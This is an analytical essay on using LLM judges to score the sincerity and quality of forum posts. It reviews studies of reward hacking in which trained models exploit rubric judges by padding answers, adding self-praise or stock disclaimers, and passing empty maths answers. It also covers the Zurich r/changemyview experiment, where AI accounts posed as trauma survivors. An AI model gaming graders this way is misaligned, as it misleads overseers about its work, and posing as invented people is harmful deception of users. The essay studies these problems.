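Training a judge to agree with people would be reasonable if people could recognise sincerity, but the nearest large test gives little reason to think they can. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) asked 4,600 people whether a person or an AI had written profiles of the kind used for job applications, online dating and renting out a home. In the main experiments, participants were right 50–52% of the time. Paying them for correct answers didn't help, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right.

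They weren't answering at random, because they agreed with one another slightly more often than chance. They were using the same cues, and most of the cues were wrong:

| Cue in the profile | Participants took it as a sign of | It was in fact a sign of |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense or repetition | AI | AI |
| Grammatical problems | AI | A human author |
| Long words or rare word pairs | AI | A human author |
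| First-person writing or family topics | A human author | Neither |

Many participants also said they associated a warm, genuine tone with human authors. Jakesch and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict which profiles people would take for human, and used the classifiers to select AI-written profiles. New participants judged these to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles that people had written.

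This experiment tested judgments of authorship, not sincerity. A person can use an LLM to describe a real illness, or invent one without any help. The AI models were also several generations older than today's. Still, readers might look for some of the same cues in a sincere post, such as warmth, first-person writing and mentions of family. If developers trained a classifier on people's ratings of how sincere posts seem, it could learn the same mistaken cues, and its high agreement with the raters would look like success.

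### Invented survivors on r/changemyview

Something similar happened on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone whose comment changes their mind. Over about four months, researchers from the University of Zurich posted 1,783 AI-written comments there without telling the moderators or members. Some of the accounts had invented personal histories, including those of a male survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor, and a former surrogate mother.

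The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives the success rates from the researchers' draft: 18% for AI comments tailored to a poster's age, gender and politics, 17% for generic AI comments, and about 3% for human commenters. These rates are hard to interpret. The AI accounts received 137 deltas in total, which is less than 8% of their comments, so the percentages must be based on something other than all comments.

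The researchers told the moderators only after finishing the experiment. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it. The moderators complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the original copy of the draft is no longer public.

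The episode shows that accounts with invented traumas could take part in a community for months, reportedly without members noticing. It doesn't show that an LLM judge would have believed them, because the readers were people. It also doesn't show that the invented identities changed anyone's mind, because the reported results don't separate comments with a false life story from those without one. The Decoder's report suggests that the false identities were part of the tailored condition. If so, the identities and the tailoring together added only about one percentage point to what generic comments achieved. Members also award deltas for persuasive arguments, which don't have to be sincere.

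### Sincere people who write plainly

A judge that rewards expressive writing also makes the opposite mistake of marking down sincere people who don't write expressively. The payroll worker with real burnout lost marks this way in the earlier invented example. Suppose also that a woman writes that her neighbour drove her to chemotherapy every Tuesday for five months, and stops there. Under the gratitude rubric, she could get a 1 for feelings. That score would fairly measure the emotion she put into words but badly understate how grateful she is.

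People writing in a second language may be at particular risk of being misjudged. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research showing that the extra effort of using a second language can make truthful accounts simpler and less detailed, so that they resemble deceptive ones. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, grammatical problems made readers suspect an AI, although such problems were more common in human writing.

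The same cue can also mean different things in different cultures. Chen and colleagues warn that a model may mistake culturally normal restraint for disengagement. According to research that Velutharambath and colleagues cite, liars use the first person less in individualistic cultures and more in collectivistic ones, so a rule that works in one country could flag honest people as liars in another.

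It is less clear how many points an LLM judge would deduct from such writers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that LLM reviewers hardly penalised non-native English, but the papers they tested had no grammatical mistakes, and a reviewer of science can also consider methods and results. A judge of sincerity can consider little besides how the disclosure is written. To measure the penalty, researchers would need independently verified disclosures from people who write in different ways, and none of the studies above had such a collection.

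Making the judge more suspicious would not fix this. With a simple prompt, the LLMs that Velutharambath and colleagues tested classified most of the arguments as truthful. When the researchers prompted the smaller models to reason step by step, those models classified more arguments as deceptive, but their overall accuracy hardly improved. On a forum, a change like that would catch more performers but also reject more sincere members, most likely those whose honest writing resembles what the judge classifies as deceptive.

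## What happens when writers optimise against the score?

When writers optimise against a score, the score usually rises faster than the quality of the text, and it can keep rising after quality levels off or starts to fall. Optimisation pressure is how hard someone searches for text that scores well, for example by writing many drafts and keeping the highest-scoring one. The strongest evidence about its effects comes from language models that researchers trained on a judge's scores. These results apply only partly to people, because such a model may get tens of thousands of scores, while a forum member may get one a week.

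### Picking the best of many drafts

Suppose a writer produces drafts at random, sees the judge's score for each and submits the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest score will be, on average, 1.5 standard deviations above the mean with 10 drafts, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000.

What happens to quality depends on what differs between the drafts. Suppose that

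$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + \text{style}$$

and that the two parts are independent and vary equally. The best-scoring draft will then tend to be above average in both, and each will contribute half of the gain. If the writer can vary only the style, style will contribute all of it. The table gives the average gains, where one unit is the standard deviation of either part.

| Drafts | Both vary: gain in score | Both vary: gain in quality | Only style varies: gain in score | Only style varies: gain in quality |
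|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 0 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for bell curves, which is that the two parts share the gain in proportion to their variances:

$$\text{gain in quality} = \text{gain in score} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{style})}$$

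If the standard deviation of style is twice that of quality, its variance is four times as large, so only a fifth of the gain in score comes from quality.

Someone who redrafts an argument may well find a better one, so both the style and the argument can change. The forum member who invented the scene in the car park can change only the style, because no draft will make the scene true. Optimisation is therefore most harmful when the target quality is sincerity, which rewriting can't improve.

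Random variation in the judge's scores can also raise a paper's score, and by more than style does. In the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, GPT-5.5's repeated ratings had a standard deviation of 0.48. With that much variation, an author who could submit an unchanged paper ten times and keep the best rating would gain about 0.7 points, while the difference between confident and hedged wording was 0.1 points.

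Further drafts bring less and less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on what any method of selection can achieve. For a writer who picks the best of $n$ drafts, it implies

$$\text{average gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\left(\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}\right)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between drafts. For 100 drafts the limit is 2.7 standard deviations, only slightly above the actual 2.5. Doubling that gain to 5 would take roughly two million drafts.

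But a few drafts may be enough. In the earlier forum example, 180 good posts passed, and the pass mark was one standard deviation above the average score of the other 800 posts. Suppose the writer of each of those 800 posts submitted the best of ten drafts, and that one person's drafts varied as much as different people's posts, which is a generous assumption. Then 82% of the 800 would pass instead of 16%, and only 21% of all passing posts would be good.

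### When extreme style is commoner than extreme quality

The table is based on the assumption that extreme style is as rare as extreme quality. Suppose that one draft in a thousand contains a trick that adds 20 units to its score, far more than any ordinary difference between drafts. A writer with 10 drafts will almost never hit on it, and picking the highest-scoring one will raise quality by an average of 1.1 units, as before. With 100 drafts, the average gain in quality is 1.6. With 1,000 drafts, at least one will probably contain the trick and score highest whatever its quality, so the average gain falls to 1.0, which is less than with 10 drafts.

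Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general result about accepting only drafts that score above a rising threshold. They assume that the error in the score, which here is style, is independent of quality. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve, and extreme quality is sufficiently rarer than extreme error, then the average quality of accepted drafts falls back towards that of an ordinary draft as the threshold rises. If extreme errors are as rare as on a bell curve, average quality keeps rising as long as there is better text to find.

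The scores of the two models they tested mostly resembled the second case. That is mildly reassuring, although Kwa and colleagues doubt that error and quality are really independent. A rubric with a maximum score also limits how much a trick can add, but a draft that used a trick to get full marks would still outscore every honest draft that fell short of them.

### Early evidence from reward models

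Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this problem, using reward models. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses so that it can score new ones. Because human choices are expensive to collect, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model to make the choices instead, and trained smaller reward models on them. They then optimised against the smaller models, both by picking the highest-scoring of up to 60,000 responses and by using the scores to train a language model.

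In both cases the small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For best-of-$n$ selection, the large model's score followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $d$ measures how far the selection has moved from ordinary responses, $\alpha$ is the initial benefit and $\beta$ the growing harm. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$.

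Independent errors that follow a bell curve can't explain the fall, because under the sharing rule quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues think that the search mainly reached responses unlike those the small models had learned from. For instance, longer answers might always be better in the training data but stop being better beyond a certain length. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their scores remained useful under stronger optimisation.

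More data also helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest quality that selection could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, though $\log M$ fitted almost as well. Either way, each further improvement takes several times as much data as the last. Both studies used another model in place of human judgement, so neither measured the gap between a model's preferences and what people want.

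### Training on rubric scores

The most detailed study of LLM judges under this kind of pressure is by Mahmoud and colleagues, whose formula for turning rubric criteria into a reward appeared earlier. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, a judge scored each answer against the rubric, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

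They ran the training in each subject with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and again with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked the marks against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no influence on the training. Before training, the weak judge's marks matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge's marks matched on 92% in both subjects.

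Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
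|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

According to the panel, by the end of training with the weak judge, the model did not actually satisfy most of what it appeared to have newly learned to satisfy. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, produced a similar rise in medicine.

The rate needs careful interpretation because a weak judge's verdicts sometimes change by chance, and each mistaken change counts as a new credit. Once a model has made most of the genuine improvements it can, these mistakes will also make up a larger share of new credits, even if the model gets no better at exploiting the judge.

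Other measurements suggest that the problem was real, however. In medicine, the weak judge's reward kept rising, while the reward calculated from the panel's marks rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain, falling to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

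Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to explain why the training judge had wrongly given credit in each of 53,447 cases, and sorted the explanations into three types. The examples here are invented.

- In 36% of cases, the judge credited a criterion that the answer met only in part. For example, the criterion asks for three symptoms and the answer lists two.
- In 35%, the judge treated something implied as if the answer had stated it. For example, the criterion asks for a warning about pregnancy, and the answer only recommends talking to a doctor before taking the drug.
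- In 29%, the judge accepted something related but less precise. For example, the criterion requires a particular claim about blood pressure, and the answer discusses blood pressure in general.

The weak judge made about seven times as many such mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both, so a better judge apparently has the same weaknesses. In all three types, the judge rewards an answer for sounding as if it covers the right ground.

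An operator who watches only the judge's scores may not notice any of this, because in the weak-judge runs those scores peaked at or near the end of training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign in the model. They compared the probability it assigned to its own rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. The difference stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's reward peaked. This sign helps developers training a model, but a forum can't inspect its members in the same way.

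### When the judge applies the rubric correctly

A more accurate judge won't help if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical model from the strong-judge run with the original model on 500 questions. The panel of three LLMs preferred the trained model's answer 85.8% of the time when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer 78.4% of the time when judging without it.

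Those percentages come from the paper's text, but its table of counts, which leaves out ties, gives 86.3% and 82.2%. Ties may explain the difference, and either pair supports the same conclusion. In 70% of the untied cases, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
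| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that criteria for including something carried 90% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 9%. Over training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and it met more of the first kind of criterion and slightly fewer of the second. Answers went from meeting 26% of the safety-disclaimer criteria to meeting 60%, and any model can meet those by adding a stock sentence.

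This qualifies the encouraging result from Walsh and Ivan, whose scoring system gave no credit for repetition. A model optimised against such a score learns to add new claims instead, some of which will match the rubric and some of which will be false. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes exploitation as overfitting to a single rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to prevent this by randomly changing which criteria count at each training step.

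The size of the reversal depends partly on the judges' instructions. The researchers told the rubric-free judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. This is sensible for medicine, but it favours the original model's shorter answers. No humans compared the two sets of answers. On HealthBench questions, whose rubrics put more weight on avoiding errors, the reversal was much weaker. The panel preferred the trained model 68% of the time with the rubric and the original 57% of the time without it.

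### How a model finds a judge's weaknesses

In ordinary training, researchers can't easily tell which weakness a model has found, because a judge has many and nobody knows the true quality of each answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting a known weakness. One judge scored each response normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a particular feature. The four features tested were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a rigid format. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the total score in eight runs, one for each feature on each of two kinds of task.

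The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, but the time it took varied widely. Wang and colleagues compared the timing with an odds ratio from early in training. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones.

| Planted preference | Task | Odds ratio | Training step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Health questions | 1.02 | 68 |
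| Certain words | Health questions | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | Following instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Rigid format | Following instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health questions | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a model learns to exploit a bias sooner when the feature the bias favours tends to appear in good work. Their explanation is that training towards good responses then also makes the feature more common. With only six cases, and no ratio far above 1, it is safer to conclude that models take longer to adopt features of bad work.

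Exploitation usually spread fast once it had begun. In every run except the one with the rigid format, which was hard for the small model to produce, the feature became at least 40% more common within 100 steps. Self-praise was slow to start but did the most harm. The model that learned it scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without a planted bonus and 42.8 before any training.

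A planted bonus of this size shows how a model exploits a weakness, but not how often real judges have one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied weaknesses that judges already had. Their judges checked answers to mathematics problems, and some accepted empty answers that contained no mathematics. For each kind of empty answer, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it:

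$$\text{exposure} = \text{rate of production} \times \text{rate of acceptance}$$

A kind of response that makes up 2% of the total and passes half the time has an exposure of 1%. With 256 responses per training step, it receives about 2.6 rewards per step.

The untrained model almost never produced such answers, so Lyu and colleagues first taught it to produce each kind occasionally. The model then exploited the judge in 12 of their 36 main runs. In all 12, it began with the kind with the highest exposure, whereas the kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Exploitation took hold after 234 to 804 rewarded responses. In the three runs without the preliminary teaching, it did not appear in 300 steps, or 76,800 responses.

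The trick also appeared only on hard problems. When most honest attempts fail, an empty answer that passes gets a large reward relative to the rest. On easy problems, honest answers pass too, so an empty one gains little advantage.

### Writers who get few scores

People can discover a judge's weaknesses from less feedback than these models need, because they can draw a lesson from one featured post and learn from other people's scores. If they learned as the models do, few would ever find those weaknesses, since a forum member who posts once a week would need more than four years to collect 234 rewarded posts. Members also already write in confessional and reflective styles. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, these styles have a high rate of production, so members are likely to pick them up long before they find an obscure trick.

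No study has followed human writers as they adapt to an LLM judge's scores. The closest experiment is in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), where a model revised each text only five times and received no further training. The experiment began with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. An LLM judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 for conventions, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score and suggested improvements. A second copy of the same LLM then revised the essay, and the process repeated. Three people with a background in the humanities also rated every version.

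When GPT-3.5 was both writer and judge, its scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Human ratings kept improving only for conventions (grammar and punctuation). Ratings for depth, detail and style levelled off after one revision or later declined. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but human ratings of its later revisions were rising.

Most of this inflation seems to have come from the earlier conversation in the judge's context, not from the essays, so the result doesn't prove that five rounds are enough to game a judge. When the same LLM scored each GPT-3.5 essay without that conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ratings. The gap between the two also became statistically insignificant when the judge and the writer were given different amounts of the history. A forum can avoid this problem by having its judge score each draft without the earlier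 conversation.

Even without training a model, software can apply more pressure than five rounds do. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote another model's instructions to raise a judge's score. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, so the optimiser added a stock introduction full of them to every explanation. This raised the scores without adding substance to the explanations.

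The same project shows how operators can mislead themselves by, in effect, optimising a judge against their own test. Its developers adjusted the judge until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a small sample, but on the full collection it agreed on only 52%.

A writer who knows the rubric may not need any scores. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave the untrained model the rubric for each medical question, the panel scored its answers 0.75. The model trained with the weak judge, which answered without the rubric, never scored above 0.38. This comparison exaggerates what a forum member could gain, because the medical rubrics often listed the facts an answer should contain. A criterion like "emotional openness" includes no such facts, though an LLM can still meet it in a single draft.

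## How serious is it in a community of ordinary members?

In a community of ordinary members, stylistic mimicry is usually a modest problem when scores only help to rank posts, but it can do harm when they automatically decide prizes or bans. Most members seldom post and rarely see a score, so they have few chances to learn the classifier's weaknesses. They also know one another, so being caught could damage their reputation. Any harm to the community is likely to be slow, as members learn which writing scores well, their posts become more alike, and those who write plainly gradually leave. Researchers have measured only parts of this process.

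### What holds members back

Suppose that having a post featured is worth $G$ to a member, that others would discover an invented story with probability $p$, and that discovery would cost the member $L$ in lost standing. Inventing the story pays only if

$$G > pL$$

Suppose being featured is worth 1, the chance of discovery is 5%, and a long-standing member would lose 50 if caught. The expected loss is 2.5, so the invention isn't worth it. Someone who joined yesterday might lose only 2, which makes the expected loss 0.1. These numbers are hypothetical, but a difference like this could give a forum reason to trust its regulars more than its newcomers.

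This restraint is weak if members seldom discover fabrications, and the accounts with invented traumas on r/changemyview lasted for months. It also doesn't prevent mimicry that nobody considers wrong, such as unknowingly picking up the confessional style of the featured posts. Such mimicry is probably much more common among ordinary members than fabrication.

### How the damage could build up

Members can learn what a judge likes from the posts it features. In *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 217 people about sites such as Reddit, Stack Exchange and Zhihu, and interviewed 11 users. They cite earlier work suggesting that people imitate peers who get rewarded and that new users follow members with a high reputation. There is less evidence for the later steps.

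| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Members copy what earns rewards | Earlier research supports this, but it did not involve LLM judges |
| Writing converges on the rewarded style | Inferred for forums. On Freelancer.com, average proposal scores rose after LLMs arrived, but applicants there were competing for paid work |
| Plain contributors leave | Inferred, apart from individual complaints |

Some of those complaints come from the EA Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed*, a daily reader describes 15 to 20 new posts a day, many of them long, AI-written and from brand-new accounts. The reader says that even seeing the titles makes them want to leave, and that genuine newcomers get lost among these posts. In the same discussion, another member, who works more than 60 hours a week, reports posting less because of the hostility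 to AI help. Without a chatbot to help with drafting, that member often wouldn't write at all. Both the fluent posts and the reaction against them may therefore drive people away, though a few complaints can't show how many.

It would be hard to prove that a judge had caused members to leave. On Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, the number of new questions a month fell from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024. Pang and colleagues think AI sped up the decline but was not its only cause. A forum that lost its plain writers in those years would struggle to tell whether its judge had discouraged them or they had started asking a chatbot instead.

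### Ranking comments by curiosity and compassion

Researchers have tested rankings based on Jigsaw's scores for attributes such as curiosity and compassion. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) reproduces the attributes' definitions. A comment shows curiosity if its author tries to clarify something or asks further questions "to better understand another person or idea."

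A rater can see that a comment asks a question but has to guess whether its author wants to understand anyone. A member could end any comment with "I'd love to hear how others see this" and never read the replies. The definition of compassion has a similar weakness, because it covers a comment that "shows concern", whatever its author feels.

Such gaps can appear before anyone tries to exploit them. In the experiment by Saltz and colleagues, the comments ranked highest for curiosity seemed to one reader like "rhetorical questions" that weren't worth answering.

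Saltz and colleagues took comments from two New York Times articles, one about restaurants and one a political opinion piece. Each reader saw ten comments from each article, either in the website's own order or ranked by their scores for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories. On a four-point scale, readers rated the political comments 2.13 for informativeness in the original order, 2.65 when ranked by curiosity and 2.69 when ranked by constructiveness. Ranking by personal stories made no significant difference there, and some readers saw the stories as emotional or biased, but it made the restaurant comments seem more informative.

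This experiment can't show gaming, because the commenters had already published their comments on the newspaper's website and the readers saw them in a mock-up, so nobody could adapt to the ranking. Saltz and colleagues suggest that later studies could try nudges or rewards for commenters based on what they write. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* also lists giving feedback to commenters as a use for its scores. Either practice would help commenters learn what scores well.

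A much larger trial has the same limitation. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned each person to the normal feed or one of five alternatives:

- The first moved posts up according to the average of several Jigsaw attributes.
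- The second did the same but also moved posts down for qualities such as insults and moral outrage.
- The third used GPT-4o to find posts that challenged political stereotypes.
- The fourth used an LLM to find political posts that both Republicans and Democrats would value.
- The fifth added news from credible sources.

Taken together, the five feeds reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, and reported somewhat worse experiences overall.

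Ranking by the Jigsaw attributes alone did not significantly reduce hostility. Adding penalties for negative qualities produced a significant reduction of 0.042 standard deviations, but the difference between the two feeds could have been due to chance. The case for rewarding curiosity and compassion on their own is therefore weaker than the overall result suggests.

The extension changed what participants read but not who saw their posts. Most of the authors they read were outside the trial and had no way of knowing about it. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't measure what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. They expect popular authors would adapt and count this as a likely benefit, since politicians and journalists might write more constructively.

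They could be right even if some of the change is insincere. The aim was to make readers less hostile, and a respectful post may do that even if its author feels no respect. Mimicry matters less here than on the burnout forum, where readers need to know that someone has lived through what the post describes. It would still matter if authors learned to add a compassionate opening to an otherwise hostile post.

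### How forums handle fluent posts with little substance

At present, the fluent posts that trouble forums are mostly the work of LLMs. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, has responded strictly. By one moderator's account, it receives about a dozen submissions a day that are obviously AI-written. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* told members not to submit unedited or lightly edited LLM text, but the site enforced its rules inconsistently on established users. It replaced them with the rules in *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy*:

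- Authors must put LLM-written text in a labelled block that names the model.
- Software automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on an AI-writing detector. This now applies to established users too, and the moderators planned to lower the threshold.
- First-time users may use almost no LLM text.
- Established users may still use LLMs for research and light editing. People who aren't fluent in English may write in their own language and have an LLM translate it word for word.

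LessWrong has this policy because readers use a post to learn what its author believes. If an LLM wrote a sentence, the author may not hold the view it expresses, or may hold it less confidently. LessWrong is trying to select for something close to sincerity, and its proxy is text that doesn't look LLM-written.

Authors can misjudge their own LLM-assisted work without trying to deceive anyone. One member described dictating posts and having Claude tidy the transcripts, and at first noticed nothing wrong with the results. On rereading, the member found them basically useless to other readers and replaced almost every sentence. The member mostly blamed the dictation, which had left out too much explanation. The gaps had been easy to miss at first because the member already understood the points.

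The detector doesn't measure how much an author has relied on an LLM either. Another established author pointed to four popular posts written with substantial LLM help and asked whether they would need labels. A moderator answered that they looked fine and that the software wouldn't have flagged them. That may be sensible, since the author had edited the posts and stood behind their content, but it means a post's style affects whether the site rejects it.

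Screening for LLM writing can also reject human writing. Nick Laing, a regular contributor to the EA Forum, wrote a first comment on LessWrong about a study of melatonin and heart disease. LessWrong rejected it as LLM-written, although he says he has never used an LLM to write a comment. When he reread it, he thought the opening sentence was bland enough to seem machine-written. He didn't know whether software or a moderator had made the mistake.

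LessWrong uses Pangram's AI-text detector. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer reports that it classified one passage of an essay he wrote himself as entirely AI-written, with high confidence. When he submitted the whole essay, about 5,000 words, it classified all of it as human-written. The detector may therefore be less reliable on short comments than on long posts.

False flags on human writing seem to be rare. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared detectors by how often they flagged human writing and missed AI writing. According to *America Has a Pangram Problem*, a University of Chicago test found that Pangram flagged almost no human writing in a sample of about 3,000 texts, most of them 500 to 1,000 words long. The company puts the rate at one in 10,000. At that rate, a forum checking 500 human-written posts a month would wrongly flag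 one about every 20 months. The rate on LessWrong could be higher, because a lower threshold flags more human writing as well as more AI writing.

Even an accurate detector of LLM writing can't tell whether a post has substance. *An Experiment on LLM Evaluation, Proxy Judgment, and Hallucination Assessment Under Constraint* describes five small tests of an LLM as a grader. In one, the model treated the nickname "Romeo" as a direct quotation. LessWrong rejected the essay automatically under its rule on LLM writing. The tests may have been weak, but the software couldn't assess that. It also wouldn't reject an empty post that a person had written unaided.

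Moderators reject some posts and comments for their content. An older copy of LessWrong's *Moderation Log* includes a rejected comment that calls a post "interesting and important" and then mostly repeats its ideas. *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that the site keeps rejected posts public so that other people can catch moderators' mistakes.

Other sites leave more of the decision to readers. Since July 2026, the EA Forum has used Pangram to label posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. It leaves the rest unlabeled, and authors can dispute a label. Substack, a newsletter platform, lets readers scan posts and comments of more than 100 words, according to *Substack's AI Detector Isn't Broken*. Authors can report an error. They can also turn the scan off for a particular post, but readers then see that detection is unavailable.

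An operator choosing between these approaches may hear mostly from regulars. Pang and colleagues suspect that the most active members favour strict rules, while less active ones would rather let posts compete. Newcomers are the most burdened by strict rules and have the least influence over them.

### What fifty imitations would cost

Suppose a forum receives 1,000 posts in a month, each by a different person, and 200 of them are good. An LLM judge passes 80% of the good posts and 10% of the rest, or 160 good posts and 80 others, so 67% of the passed posts are good. If 50 more posts imitate the style of the good ones and the judge passes 60% of them, the share of passed posts that are good falls to 59%.

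| Imitations submitted | Good posts passed | Imitations passed | Other posts passed | Share of passed posts that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 0 | 80 | 67% |
| 50 | 160 | 30 | 80 | 59% |
| 133 | 160 | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| 200 | 160 | 120 | 80 | 44% |

If the forum features 24 randomly chosen posts from those that passed, readers will see about 14 good ones instead of 16. The result is almost the same if existing members restyle 50 of the weaker posts rather than add new ones, because the share of good posts among those that passed then falls to 60%.

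Losing contributors who write plainly could do more damage and be harder to notice. The judge rejects 40 good posts every month, perhaps because they are plainly written. If the 40 people who wrote them stopped posting, the forum would lose a fifth of its good posts, but 67% of the posts that passed would still be good. The judge would appear to have improved, since it would now pass every good post submitted. An operator who tracks only precision would miss this loss, but could detect it by also tracking whether people return after a rejection.

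When the score only partly determines the order of posts, a fall from 67% to 59% is probably tolerable. A reader who opens an empty post loses a minute or two, and votes and replies can move the post down. Good posts that the judge underrated remain available, so other members can still find and recommend them.

If the forum automatically paid $50 for every post that passed, the 30 successful imitations would cost it $1,500 a month. The number of imitations would probably also rise above 50, because the prize increases $G$, the reward for being featured, and may attract people who have no standing to lose.

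Automatic bans would be worse still, because banning everyone whose post failed would remove 40 of the forum's 200 good writers in the first month and leave 30 of the 50 imitators. Rejecting a single post does less harm if the author can appeal or try again. But a newcomer whose first honest comment fails may not bother to do either.

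## How serious is it when imitation is cheap for everyone, or run by an adversary?

When LLMs let everyone produce good-sounding text with little effort, a score can lose most of its value within two years, even if nobody sets out to deceive. An adversary who posts in volume can do more damage in a month. If someone added 10,000 imitations to the earlier example of a forum with 1,000 posts, fewer than 3% of the posts that passed would be good. Researchers have measured the effects of widespread imitation in journals and job markets, where people usually make the final decision. Estimates of the damage from an adversary rest mostly on arithmetic, because documented attacks on quality classifiers are scarce.

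### When complex writing stopped being a good sign

Precise accounts of difficult research tend to contain long sentences and technical words, so complex writing used to be weak evidence of good science. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether it still is. The study used 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, dated January 2018 to June 2024.

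To detect LLM use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the originals and the rewrites. A later abstract counted as LLM-assisted if its words were closer to the rewrites. They measured complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which gives easier texts higher scores:

$$\text{reading ease} = 206.8 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

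On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where lower scores mean harder text, a text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 65, while one with 25 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word scores about 12. The formula doesn't measure meaning, so the nonsense essays that fooled e-rater would probably count as very complex.

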